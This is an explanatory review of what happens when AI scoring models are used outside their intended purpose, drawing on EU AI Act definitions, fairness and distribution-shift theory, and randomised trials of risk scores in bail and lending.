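# AI models used outside their intended purpose: harms to human rights, breaches of law, and the assessments meant to prevent them

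## What an intended use is and how a model comes to be used differently

The intended use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the task its developers built and tested it to do, for certain people and under certain conditions. An organisation can put the model to a different use, by choice or without noticing, and the model will usually keep producing outputs. In the new setting, those outputs may be wrong or unfair. People can lose money, work or their liberty as a result, and the organisation may have broken the law. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets strict duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, policing and public benefits.

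In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits office that pays income support has too few reviewers to check every file, so it buys a model that scores them. A software company trained the model on the results of past reviews, and a higher score means that a reviewer is more likely to find a mistake in the payments. The company tested the score for one use, choosing which files staff should review first while the payments continue. Some months later, the office starts to suspend payments to everyone whose score passes a threshold until they prove they are entitled to them. The model, the claimants and their data have not changed, but a false alarm that used to take up an hour of a reviewer's time now leaves a family without its rent money.

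### Models, systems and the bodies behind them

A caseworker cannot use a model by itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a current neural-network model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the plan of calculations that uses them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for entering data and receiving results. In the benefits office, the model computes the number, while the other components fetch the claimant's records and show the caseworker a ranked list.

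The law draws the boundary between a model and a system less neatly. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model. Courts have still had to draw the boundary. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat over obscene material, it attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model, because the components they had added led the model to produce the material.

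The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act, gives the legal definitions. A provider is a body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority, such as an employer, a hospital or a benefits office; someone who uses a chatbot privately at home is not a deployer. The distinction matters because the provider knows what it tested, while deployers, according to Recital 93 of the Act's explanatory preamble (text at ai-act-law.eu), are best placed to know how people will use the system and whom it will affect, and so can spot risks that nobody foresaw during development.

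The intended purpose of a system is the use its provider intends for it, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider sets this out in writing in the instructions for use, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. Article 3 defines "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. A score intended for ranking files therefore performs well, in the Act's sense, if it ranks them well. That doesn't show how well it works as a ground for stopping payments, and there may be no data on that use.

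Intended purpose and intended use usually match, but they can differ because the purpose depends on what the provider wrote and the use depends on what the provider built and tested. Suppose the company's brochure offers the score for "all benefit types" but the company tested it only on income support. An office that applies the score to disability payments is within the intended purpose but outside the intended use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general argument using self-driving cars as an example. Engineers evaluate such a car within a set range of roads, weather and traffic, and any conclusion about other conditions needs further evidence. On this view, the range is part of the claim about the car's performance.

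The Act uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to mean use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The term does not imply bad intent. For example, a company that sells an error score to a benefits office can probably foresee that someone will want to use it to stop payments.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A mismatch is a difference between the intended use and the actual use. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) offers a helpful way to look for one, by defining a system's "context of use" as two things together: the environment in which the system is active and the role that people have given it there. Either can change while the system stays as it was. A new role means another task or another decision, and a new environment means other people or other conditions:

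- Another task: a political discussion site takes a filter that learned to catch hate speech in public forums and uses it to remove "sensitive" posts.
- Other people: a nurse measures a child's blood pressure with a cuff made for adults.
- Another decision resting on the output: a landlord chooses tenants by a credit score that a lender designed for loans.
- Changed conditions: a chatbot with training data from 2020 recommends the favourite shares of the pandemic to an investor in 2025.

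The examples of the filter, the cuff and the chatbot come from *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), which catalogues 30 kinds of bias. The paper describes "use-case bias" as arising when people reuse, repurpose or misunderstand a system, and expresses it in set notation. M is what the model has learned, D is the information in its training and test data, and S is what the real setting requires. A model that works in its first setting, S₁, behaves in ways that lie in M ∩ D ∩ S₁, where all three agree. In a second setting, S₂, the same behaviour still lies in M ∩ D but falls outside S₂. M and D have not changed, so a developer who repeats the original test on the same data will get the same good result. Ageing differs slightly because S itself changes while D remains a snapshot of the past.

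Engineers call part of this problem out-of-distribution failure. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as failure on inputs, environments or tasks that were absent from the model's training. The definition covers the filter, and would cover a scoring model applied to a new group of claimants, but it does not cover the benefits office. The files there resemble the training data and the score is as accurate as it was when the model was bought, so a check on the incoming data would not detect a problem. Only the consequence of an error has changed. How many families bear that consequence depends on, among other things, the base rate, which is the share of claimants whose files really contain a mistake.

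Real cases can combine several kinds. If the office also begins to score disability claims, it adds other people to its new decision.

### How a mismatch arises

Sometimes nobody has written down a model's intended use. IBM lists this as a non-technical governance risk in its AI Risk Atlas, a taxonomy it describes as drawn from earlier research, real examples and experts. In *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI*, IBM says that the relevant risks of a foundation model (a large model that others adapt to many purposes) depend on its intended use, and may change when the use does. If nobody has specified how, where and for what people will use the model, the relevant risks are hard to identify, let alone reduce. A neighbouring entry, *Improper usage risk for AI*, covers people who reuse a model for something its designers never meant, without understanding its original data, design intent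 and goals. An incomplete definition is the more basic fault, because staff cannot notice that they have departed from an intended use if nobody described it.

IBM labels the incomplete definition "specific to generative AI", which seems too narrow. The benefits score generates no text or images, and a contract that reads only "risk scoring for claims" would leave its use just as open. General testing can't make up for an incomplete definition either. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) points out that benchmarks, the standard tests for models, mostly don't account for the buyer's intended use. They can give a general idea of how fair or toxic a model's output is, but that may mean little for a particular job.

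In other cases the provider described the intended use, but the description never reached the person using the system. In a large office, the person who signs the contract is rarely the caseworker who later sees the score, and the manual can easily stay in the purchasing department. The manual can also go out of date, because providers can change a system without notifying its deployers (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). And a manual only helps a reader who knows what to look for. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and concluded that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. Interviews cannot show how large that group is, but FRA found the difficulty among both providers and deployers.

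A model's instructions are lost more completely when a second office reuses its output. For example, one department buys a score and stores it in a shared database, where another department finds it in a column headed "risk", without the instructions. In credit scoring, the organisations that use the scores are already openly separate from the one that runs the system. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a credit agency that runs the scoring system and passes the scores to third parties, who then decide on loans, housing, healthcare or telephone contracts.

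A use can also change within a single office, in steps too small for anyone to call a new use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, describes a courier company that uses AI to track parcels and catch labelling errors and odd routes. The Commission places this outside the high-risk category, provided the company does not also intend the system to assess its workers' performance. A manager could start using the same software for that purpose just by looking up which drivers had the odd routes.

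The benefits office could have started suspending payments in the same way. Reviewers start with the highest scores, and a backlog builds up. Someone suggests holding payments until the reviews are done, and holds eventually become routine. Automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output, makes each step easier. In another of the Commission's examples, people formally review the output of a system for background checks on job applicants, but in practice that output heavily influences who advances.

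General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have no single intended use. The Act defines them by their ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". In open-ended domains, developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The company that builds a system on top of the model, or the organisation that deploys it, therefore has to specify a use and test for it. The same applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, according to the European Commission, normally counts as a system because it has an interface.

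Providers may be tempted to describe such products as broadly as possible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them. Ruling them out in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If this reading holds, vague wording widens the intended purpose without widening the range of uses that have been tested.

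### Misunderstanding and abuse

A caseworker misunderstands the tool in good faith if they take a high score to mean that a person is cheating, when it means that a reviewer may find a mistake. An official who knows what the score means and uses it to drive an unpopular group off benefits is abusing the tool. The fraudsters behind the deepfake Facebook advertisements that Allmendinger and colleagues mention are also abusing AI. On the European Commission's *Recital 28* page, lawmakers describe the worst abuses as the use of AI for manipulation, exploitation and social control, which the Act bans.

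The legal term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not distinguish mistaken misuse from deliberate misuse, since it depends on whether the behaviour was predictable, not on motive. The distinction matters a great deal for prevention. Clear instructions, training and an impact assessment (a structured study, before use, of whom a system could harm and how badly) can help an office that wants to use its score properly, but they do little to stop a fraudster. Some cases fall in between, as when an office begins in error but carries on because the suspensions save money. Once its own staff have told it that the suspensions are affecting the wrong people, it can no longer claim that it misunderstood.

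### Harm to people and trouble with the law

Using an AI model outside its intended purpose can harm the human rights of the people its output concerns. Recital 48 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists many rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that AI can affect, including private life, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. For public benefits, Recital 58, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, adds social protection and human dignity. People can also lose their liberty. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which draws on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues, cites wrongful arrests after flawed facial recognition.

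The benefits office could affect most of these rights at once. A suspension interrupts a family's social security. If false alarms are more common among, say, migrants or single mothers, the office may be discriminating against them. Calculating the score from records that the office collected for another purpose raises a question of privacy, and if nobody can explain the score to a claimant, the claimant has no effective way to contest it. Claimants would also find it hard to cope with a mistake, because they typically depend on the payment, as the Commission observes in its draft on sensitive uses, and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority that makes it.

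Compliance harm falls on the organisation and includes fines, decisions that a court declares unlawful, and liability to the people affected. Allmendinger and colleagues give the AI Act's maximum fine for prohibited practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Harm to people and a breach of the Act can each occur without the other. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for systems on its list of sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the office can leave a family without money and breach none of those duties, although data protection, equality and administrative law already bind it. After that date, the office would break the law if it failed to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 of the Act requires of certain deployers, even if all its suspensions were correct and no claimant was worse off.

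Some evidence suggests that harm to people often does not register as a cost to companies. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk reports that companies on US stock markets must file for investors. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the event or in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of cases involving technical failures and attacks, but in 2% of cases involving harms to society at large. They left out, for example, a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The study did not measure what companies paid, so some of the undisclosed harms may still have been expensive.

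Under the Commission's interpretation, a system that only flags benefit claims for a human to investigate is high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The benefits office's system was therefore high-risk when the office bought it, before the office used it to stop payments. Changing the system's purpose has separate legal consequences.

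## Why a model that is fair in one setting can be unfair in another

When developers call a model fair, they usually mean something they have measured, for example that it wrongly flags the same share of people in every group. The result depends on both the model and the people in the test. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias only has meaning relative to a goal or a reference, so behaviour that looks biased in one setting may be intentional in another. An office that moves a fair model to a new setting therefore has to ask whether the measurement would give the same result there, and whether anyone measured what matters for the new decision.

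### From emergent bias to deployment bias

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, described this problem long before public offices began to use machine learning. It uses the term "emergent bias" for bias that appears only when real people use a finished system, as distinct from prejudices that designers carry over from society and the effects of technical limits. Emergent bias can arise because knowledge or values in society have changed, or because the users are not the people the designers had in mind. One of the paper's examples is a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where few people can read. A factory inspection would not reveal the problem, because it depends on who uses the machine.

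*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that people who set out to build fair models keep missing such problems because of the habits of computer science. Students learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. This leads to the "framing trap", in which developers treat fairness as a property of the model, although the model and the people around it produce the decision together. For example, a developer might promise a court that certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk will keep the racial disparity in treatment below some percentage. That promise may be wrong if the judge follows the score in only some cases, and meaningless if the judge also overrides it more readily for some kinds of defendant.

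*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) argues that the AI Act's division of duties between provider and deployer can make this trap harder to avoid, because it hides the connections between the system, its use and the people affected.

The portability trap comes from programmers' habit of valuing code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages this habit because the same algorithm can sort people by their risk of reoffending, defaulting on a loan or doing a job badly. Selbst and colleagues warn that a solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another, even when the settings are two court districts. Modelling the staff and rules of one court more accurately makes a system less suited to other courts.

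*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes how researchers who don't account for the institution using a model may treat lending and pretrial detention as the same problem. Practitioners also found ready-made toolkits for repairing unfairness hard to adapt to their own models and uses, according to *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022).

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call it "deployment bias" when people use a model for a problem other than the one it was meant to solve. They list it as one of seven sources of harm, each tied to a step in building or using a model, so a team can ask where a fault entered and whether a proposed repair reaches that step. Their example is a tool for predicting future crime that courts use "off-label" to help decide the length of a sentence. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, in *ECHO*, add that deployment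 bias often involves a shift from assisting people to acting autonomously. The benefits office makes this shift when it lets a score stop payments without waiting for a review.

### What changes when the people change

The effect of a new population can be written as a sum. Let x be the contents of a claimant's file, y whether the file contains a mistake, and f(x) the model's output. The penalty J is 1 if the model flags a correct file or misses a mistake, and 0 otherwise. P(x, y) is the probability of such a file among the people on whom developers built and tested the model, and Q(x, y) is the probability among the people on whom the office uses it.

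Expected error in development = Σ P(x, y) · J(f(x), y)

Expected error in use = Σ Q(x, y) · J(f(x), y)

An early version of *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes training as a search for the model with the smallest average error in the setting the training data came from. The search takes no account of the setting where the model will be used. A good test result carries over if the data in the two settings follow the same distribution. If they don't, the model may do better or worse in use, and the test cannot show which.

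The difference can take several forms, because P(x, y) splits into P(x) · P(y | x), or equally into P(y) · P(x | y):

- The inputs change (covariate shift). More claimants have irregular earnings, but a file with given contents is as likely as before to have a mistake in it.
- The base rate changes (label shift). A better application form prevents many mistakes, and the remaining files with mistakes look the way such files always did.
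- The link between inputs and outcome changes (concept shift). Parliament alters the rule on partners' income, so a payment that used to be correct for a given file is now wrong.

The link between a measurement and what it indicates can also differ between groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and genders. A model that applies the same interpretation of HbA1c to everyone may not work well for any group.

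A small overall shift in the data can still cause a large change for one group. Suppose P and Q, the distributions of cases in the original and new settings, agree except for 5% of the probability. The model's error rate over the whole caseload can then rise by at most five percentage points. But if a minority makes up 5% of claimants, the shift may fall entirely on them, and the model could go from being right about all of them to being wrong about all of them.

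In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derived upper limits on how far a model can fall short of group fairness when the inputs or the base rate change. They compared these limits with real-world data and could estimate them even where their simplifying assumptions held only roughly. The method requires a bound on how much the new population differs from the old one, which an office with no data on its new claimants won't have.

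Fresh data from the new setting would help with all these changes, but they are hard to collect. A benefits office learns the true outcome only for the files it reviews. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap at the lender Upstart, which has repayment data only for people who received a loan.

### The same error rates with a different base rate

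When training data is selective, the base rate can differ greatly between training and use. Suppose the software company trained the benefits score on files that staff had picked out because something looked odd, and one in five of these had a mistake. The office then runs the score on every file, and only one in fifty has a mistake.

The score flags 80% of the files that contain a mistake (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90% of the correct files (its specificity), so its false positive rate is 10%. Among 1,000 files at the 20% base rate, 200 have a mistake, and the score flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 correct files. At a 2% base rate, only 20 files have a mistake, and the score flags 16 of them, but it also flags 98 of the 980 correct files.

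| Setting, per 1,000 people | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 20%, specificity 90% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Base rate 2%, specificity 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Base rate 2%, specificity 80% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the top two rows. But a caseworker who has learned from experience that most flags are right, and who keeps trusting them, will now be wrong about six out of seven flagged people.

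The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use to decide whom to detain before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The thresholds for detention are therefore badly wrong there, and courts detain too many people. The size of the dataset did not prevent this, because an average over many places can be far from the rate in any one of them.

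The bottom row of the table shows a group that is poorly represented in the data, so the score wrongly flags a larger share of its correct files. A group can be poorly represented even when the sampling is perfect. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, where pregnant people may make up only 5%, so the model has less data on them to learn from. In the benefits office, a drop in specificity from 90% to 80% doubles the wrong flags, to about twelve for every right one.

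### Why equal error rates do not carry over

A model that has equal error rates for all groups when an office buys it may not keep them, because an error rate is an average over many kinds of file, and the mix of files can change.

Suppose the score wrongly flags 5% of correct files from people with steady earnings and 25% of correct files from people with irregular earnings. In one district, people with irregular earnings account for a quarter of the correct files among both long-settled residents and recent migrants. The false positive rate is then 10% for each group (three quarters of 5% plus one quarter of 25%), and the developers can correctly report equal rates. In a neighbouring district, that share is still a quarter among settled residents but three quarters among migrants, because more of them do seasonal work. The false positive rate is still 10% for residents but 20% for migrants,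 although the model scores any given file the same way in both districts.

Statisticians can state when this will not happen. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) gives conditions in terms of the inputs V, the outcome Y, the group A and the setting S:

- The gap in error rates between groups stays the same if V is independent of S given Y and A. In the benefits office, correct files from migrants would have to look alike in both districts, and so would their files with mistakes, and the same would have to hold for residents.
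- The gap in the share of people flagged stays the same if V is independent of S given A alone, which means that each group's files as a whole look alike in both districts.

Neither condition holds for the seasonal workers. If only the base rate changed, the error rates would stay the same, but the score could still flag a different number of people in each group. So if a developer reports only one measure of fairness, that measure may not hold in a new setting, even if another would.

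When groups have different base rates, two kinds of fairness conflict, and no data can remove the conflict. Suppose the office wants its flags to be right two times in three for every group, and also wants to catch 80% of the mistakes in each group. In a group of 1,000 files with a 20% base rate, the 160 right flags come with 80 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 10%. In a group of 1,000 with a 2% base rate, the 16 right flags come with only 8 wrong ones among 980 correct files, a rate of 0.8%. Equally reliable flags therefore produce very unequal false positive rates. Mathematicians have proved general versions of this result, which Wang and colleagues summarise. If base rates differ, a calibrated score, one whose stated probabilities match the real frequencies, cannot also have equal false positive rates unless it predicts perfectly. The conflict does not arise where two groups happen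 to have the same base rate, so developers may honestly report both kinds of fairness in one setting and lose one of them in the next.

### Faults that better data do not repair

Techniques for adapting a model to a new setting treat the setting as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Selbst and colleagues object that this cannot express everything that changes between social contexts. Even if the new distribution is known perfectly, the model may still predict the wrong thing, or the office using it may respond to a correct prediction with the wrong action.

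Suresh and Guttag use a chain of functions to show where these faults arise. The function s selects the sample of people, t turns the outcome that matters into the one on record, and h combines the model's output with other information to produce the actual decision. Collecting more data changes s but not t or h.

Adding data can reduce bias in one model but not in another, as in an example of two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and it improves when she adds more records of women who had them. Her co-worker finds that his model for choosing laboratory technicians rates women as less suitable, but adding more women to his data doesn't help. The data record how people had rated the candidates, so every new example repeats the raters' prejudice.

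#### Predicting the wrong target

The co-worker wanted to predict ability but predicted ratings instead. Similarly, courts want to know who will commit a crime, but they only have data on whom the police arrested, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A US health programme used the cost of patients' care to predict how much care they needed.

The benefits office's model predicts whether a reviewer would find a mistake in a file. If reviewers used to check files from one district more closely, they will have found more mistakes there, and the model will give its residents higher scores. Testing the model on similar data would make the scores look accurate, because that data contains the same distortion. The prediction is also a poor basis for the new decision, whether to suspend a payment, because the mistake may be the office's own or may have left the claimant with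 too little money.

#### Attaching the wrong action or threshold

Even when a model predicts the right thing, people must still decide how to act on its predictions. Selbst and colleagues compare screening job applications with detaining defendants. An employer that wrongly lets a candidate through conducts an extra interview, while a candidate who is wrongly rejected loses the chance at the job. If a court wrongly classes a defendant as dangerous, an innocent person may sit in jail. The acceptable balance between the errors depends on the setting and cannot be derived mathematically.

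Once people have decided how to weigh the benefit of catching a mistake against the harm of acting on a correct file, they can calculate when to act on a flagged file. Suppose catching a mistake brings 9 units of benefit and acting on a correct file does c units of harm. If p is the probability that the flagged file has a mistake, acting makes sense when 9p > c(1 − p), or equivalently when p > c/(c + 9).

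Suppose the office responds to a flag with a phone call. A call about a correct file wastes a few minutes, so c might be 1, and the office should call whenever p is above 10%. Calling everyone the score flags is then worthwhile at the 20% base rate, where 67% of flags are right, and barely worthwhile at the 2% base rate, where 14% are right. It is not worthwhile for the poorly covered group, where 8% are right.

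A wrongful suspension harms a family far more than a phone call does, since they may fall into debt or lose their home before anyone corrects it. If c is 81, the office should act only when p is above 90%. Suspending everyone with a flag then fails the test in every row of the table, including the row for the setting where the company built the score. The figures of 9, 1 and 81 are invented, and claimants might choose very different figures than the finance ministry would. But any realistic set will treat a wrongful suspension as far more harmful than a phone call, and the company's accuracy figures don't measure either harm.

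Staff might reduce the harm by checking each flag before they stop a payment, unless they rely too much on the score.

An action can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a higher bail, set because a court expects someone to reoffend, can make reoffending more likely. They also describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that made it correct. Likewise, data from years when the office kept paying claimants while it reviewed their files cannot show what happens to people whose payments stop.

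### The argument against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use these faults to argue against a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimisation". These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future, and the prediction is then used to make a decision about that person. A score for who will defraud the office next year would clearly belong to this class, but the benefits score is a borderline case because any mistake is already in the file when the model scores it.

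One argument against using AI systems to make decisions about people starts from vendors' promises, usually of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The public has accepted these systems because of those promises, so a system that breaks them is not a legitimate way to make such decisions. Seven flaws tend to cause systems to break these promises. The flaws come from steps that every such system requires, so new systems will probably have them too. Developers and deployers should therefore have to show that their system is an exception, whereas at present critics have to prove harm for each new system.

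Four of the seven problems are wrong targets, shifted populations, unequal performance between groups, and predictions that do not lead to good decisions. Social outcomes are also hard to predict at all, partly because people act on the spur of the moment. A sixth problem is that people adapt to being scored. COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use, asks whether the defendant agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal", and most defendants can guess the better answer. Finally, people need a way to contest errors, but an office that explains its model and reviews every appeal properly loses much of the time the model was supposed to save.

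To test the argument, the team reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples of predictive optimisation, and examined eight in detail. They found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. The team picked consequential systems with enough documentation to criticise, so the eight are not a random sample. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, the evidence for every flaw is partial and comes from similar systems or the team's own reasoning. The study is good evidence that the flaws recur, but it doesn't show that they are unavoidable.

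The main dispute is whether these problems are unavoidable. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Their leading example was hip and knee replacement, where a model could identify patients likely to die too soon to benefit. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem of this kind. They also point out that, by Kleinberg's own figures, the model would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for patients who would have lived, or nearly four wrong decisions for each right one. They accept, however, that this objection weakens if a model reallocates only the riskiest 1% of operations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that all four critics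 helped to write, also addresses the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it.

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Inzlicht objects that critics compare AI with an ideal when they should compare it with present practice, which he considers far worse. Human officials are inconsistent, tired and biased in ways they do not notice. For example, some people wait about four years to learn whether a government will accept or deport them. He argues that an algorithm could process their claims faster and more accurately, even with some mistakes.

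Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. But they deny that an unaided official is the only alternative. Simple formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. While Covid-19 vaccines were still scarce, US authorities gave them out by broad categories such as age and occupation, which the public could understand and argue about. A lottery among qualified applicants might be an adequate way to allocate college places.

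Inzlicht's objection is a good reason not to reject a model merely because it makes mistakes. But whether a particular model makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces has to be tested for the decision in question. In one comparison that Wang and colleagues cite, COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Those people were not judges, so we can't tell from the result whether courts do better or worse with the tool. The benefits office has even less evidence, because the company did not compare its score with caseworkers' decisions about whose payments to stop. If it compared the score with anything, it was with other ways of choosing files to review.

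The critics' demand for justification also varies with the stakes. They object little to a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday. They ask more of a public body than of a private firm, and more when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, or when the decision imposes a burden. Suspending income support meets all four conditions. Even someone who rejects a general presumption against predictive optimisation could accept that the office owes a better justification for suspending payments than it did for sorting files. Wang and colleagues (2024) also changed how they worded their thesis. In the draft's abstract they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", while in the journal version's abstract they said that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms".

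### What theory leaves open

This reasoning cannot show how often such failures happen or how badly they hurt people. The number of wrong flags in the table depends on the base rate, sensitivity and specificity, and the values in the example are invented. The limits that Chen and colleagues derived describe the worst case, which may be much worse than what usually happens. Some moves to a new setting do no harm, and a few may make a model more accurate, for instance if the new claimants have simpler files.

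How a model's faults lead to harm is particularly uncertain. Tantalaki and colleagues observe that the links between specific biases and harms remain poorly understood. Their study collected judgments from participants and a language model about which harms seemed plausible in diagnosis and hiring, so it did not measure what happened to patients or applicants. A person wrongly flagged by a model might get a short phone call or be evicted, depending on how caseworkers respond and how quickly the office corrects the error. Researchers can only learn what harm results by watching people use these systems and following what happens to those the model misclassifies.

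## Controlled experiments on use outside tested conditions

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one condition, such as whether an official sees a score, and randomly assign cases to each version. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large difference in results very probably comes from the change. Several teams have used this method to study what happens when people making decisions receive a model's predictions. Most of their experiments concern bail, lending and hiring.

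### Better predictions and worse decisions

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score affects more than an official's estimate of a risk. Supporters of risk scores in government tend to assume that a score improves the estimate and changes nothing else, including how much the risk matters to the official. The experiment involved 2,140 people in the United States, recruited online. About half decided which defendants to jail before trial, and the others decided whether the government should give people home improvement loans. The researchers trained a score for each task on past records. The loan score was based on records of borrowers from Lending Club, a private lender, although the imagined programme was a public one meant to support people on low incomes.

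If people who see a score reject more applicants, they may have raised their estimates of the risk, or they may have become less willing to accept the same risk. To separate these explanations, Green and Chen divided the participants in each setting into four groups, which differed in whether they saw the score and whether they estimated risks or made decisions. Nobody did both tasks, because estimating a risk would have made people think about risk when they decided. Green and Chen then used the average estimate from people who saw the score as the risk perceived by decision-makers who saw it, and did the same for those who did not.

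In the loan setting, the score made participants' risk estimates more accurate, but their decisions got slightly worse. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the average risk they saw in an applicant fell from 38.5% to 24.3%. Rejections should have fallen too, but they stayed at about 22–23% because people who saw the score had become more cautious. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection from someone without the score and an 18.8% chance from someone with it. In a simulation based on these results, better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the added caution raised them to 23.2%.

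Results were more mixed in the bail setting. The score made participants respond more strongly to differences in risk, so they detained fewer people who seemed safe and more who seemed dangerous. Overall detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, and the share of wrongful detentions also fell. But Black defendants had higher perceived risks on average, and in the simulation the stronger response to risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

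The participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, so an office that asked its staff whether a score had changed their priorities would probably get the wrong answer. An accuracy test would not help either, because the loan score was a success by that measure.

### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

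The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the US pretrial score whose thresholds Wang and colleagues criticised, was also tested with real officials in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes this test as the first randomised field trial of its kind. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioner who decides on bail received the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them in a randomly selected half of hearings, and worked without them in the other half.

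*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, for example, the share released without having to pay fell from 58% to 45%. But police arrested 28% of people for a new offence in the group with scores and 27% in the group without, a difference that chance can easily explain. The researchers also found no significant change in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The trial found neither the improvements the county had hoped for nor any measurable harm from the score.

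Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. The tool's developers built it from national data, which might explain the weak sorting, but the trial did not test the cause. The second is that bail hardly changed what people did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay a small amount. If so, even perfect predictions could have improved outcomes very little, because judges would have used them to set bail that had little effect.

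*Counting mistaken decisions*

It is difficult to count a commissioner's mistakes, since nobody can observe what a person would have done on release if the commissioner set bail instead. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the random assignment to get around this. Let q be the share of arrested people who would cause no trouble if released without bail. We don't know q, but chance makes it the same in both groups, apart from small random differences. Let R₁ be the share of cases with the score in which the commissioner released someone who then caused no trouble, and R₀ the same share without the score. Everyone else in q received bail unnecessarily, so

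Change in unnecessary bail = (q − R₁) − (q − R₀) = R₀ − R₁

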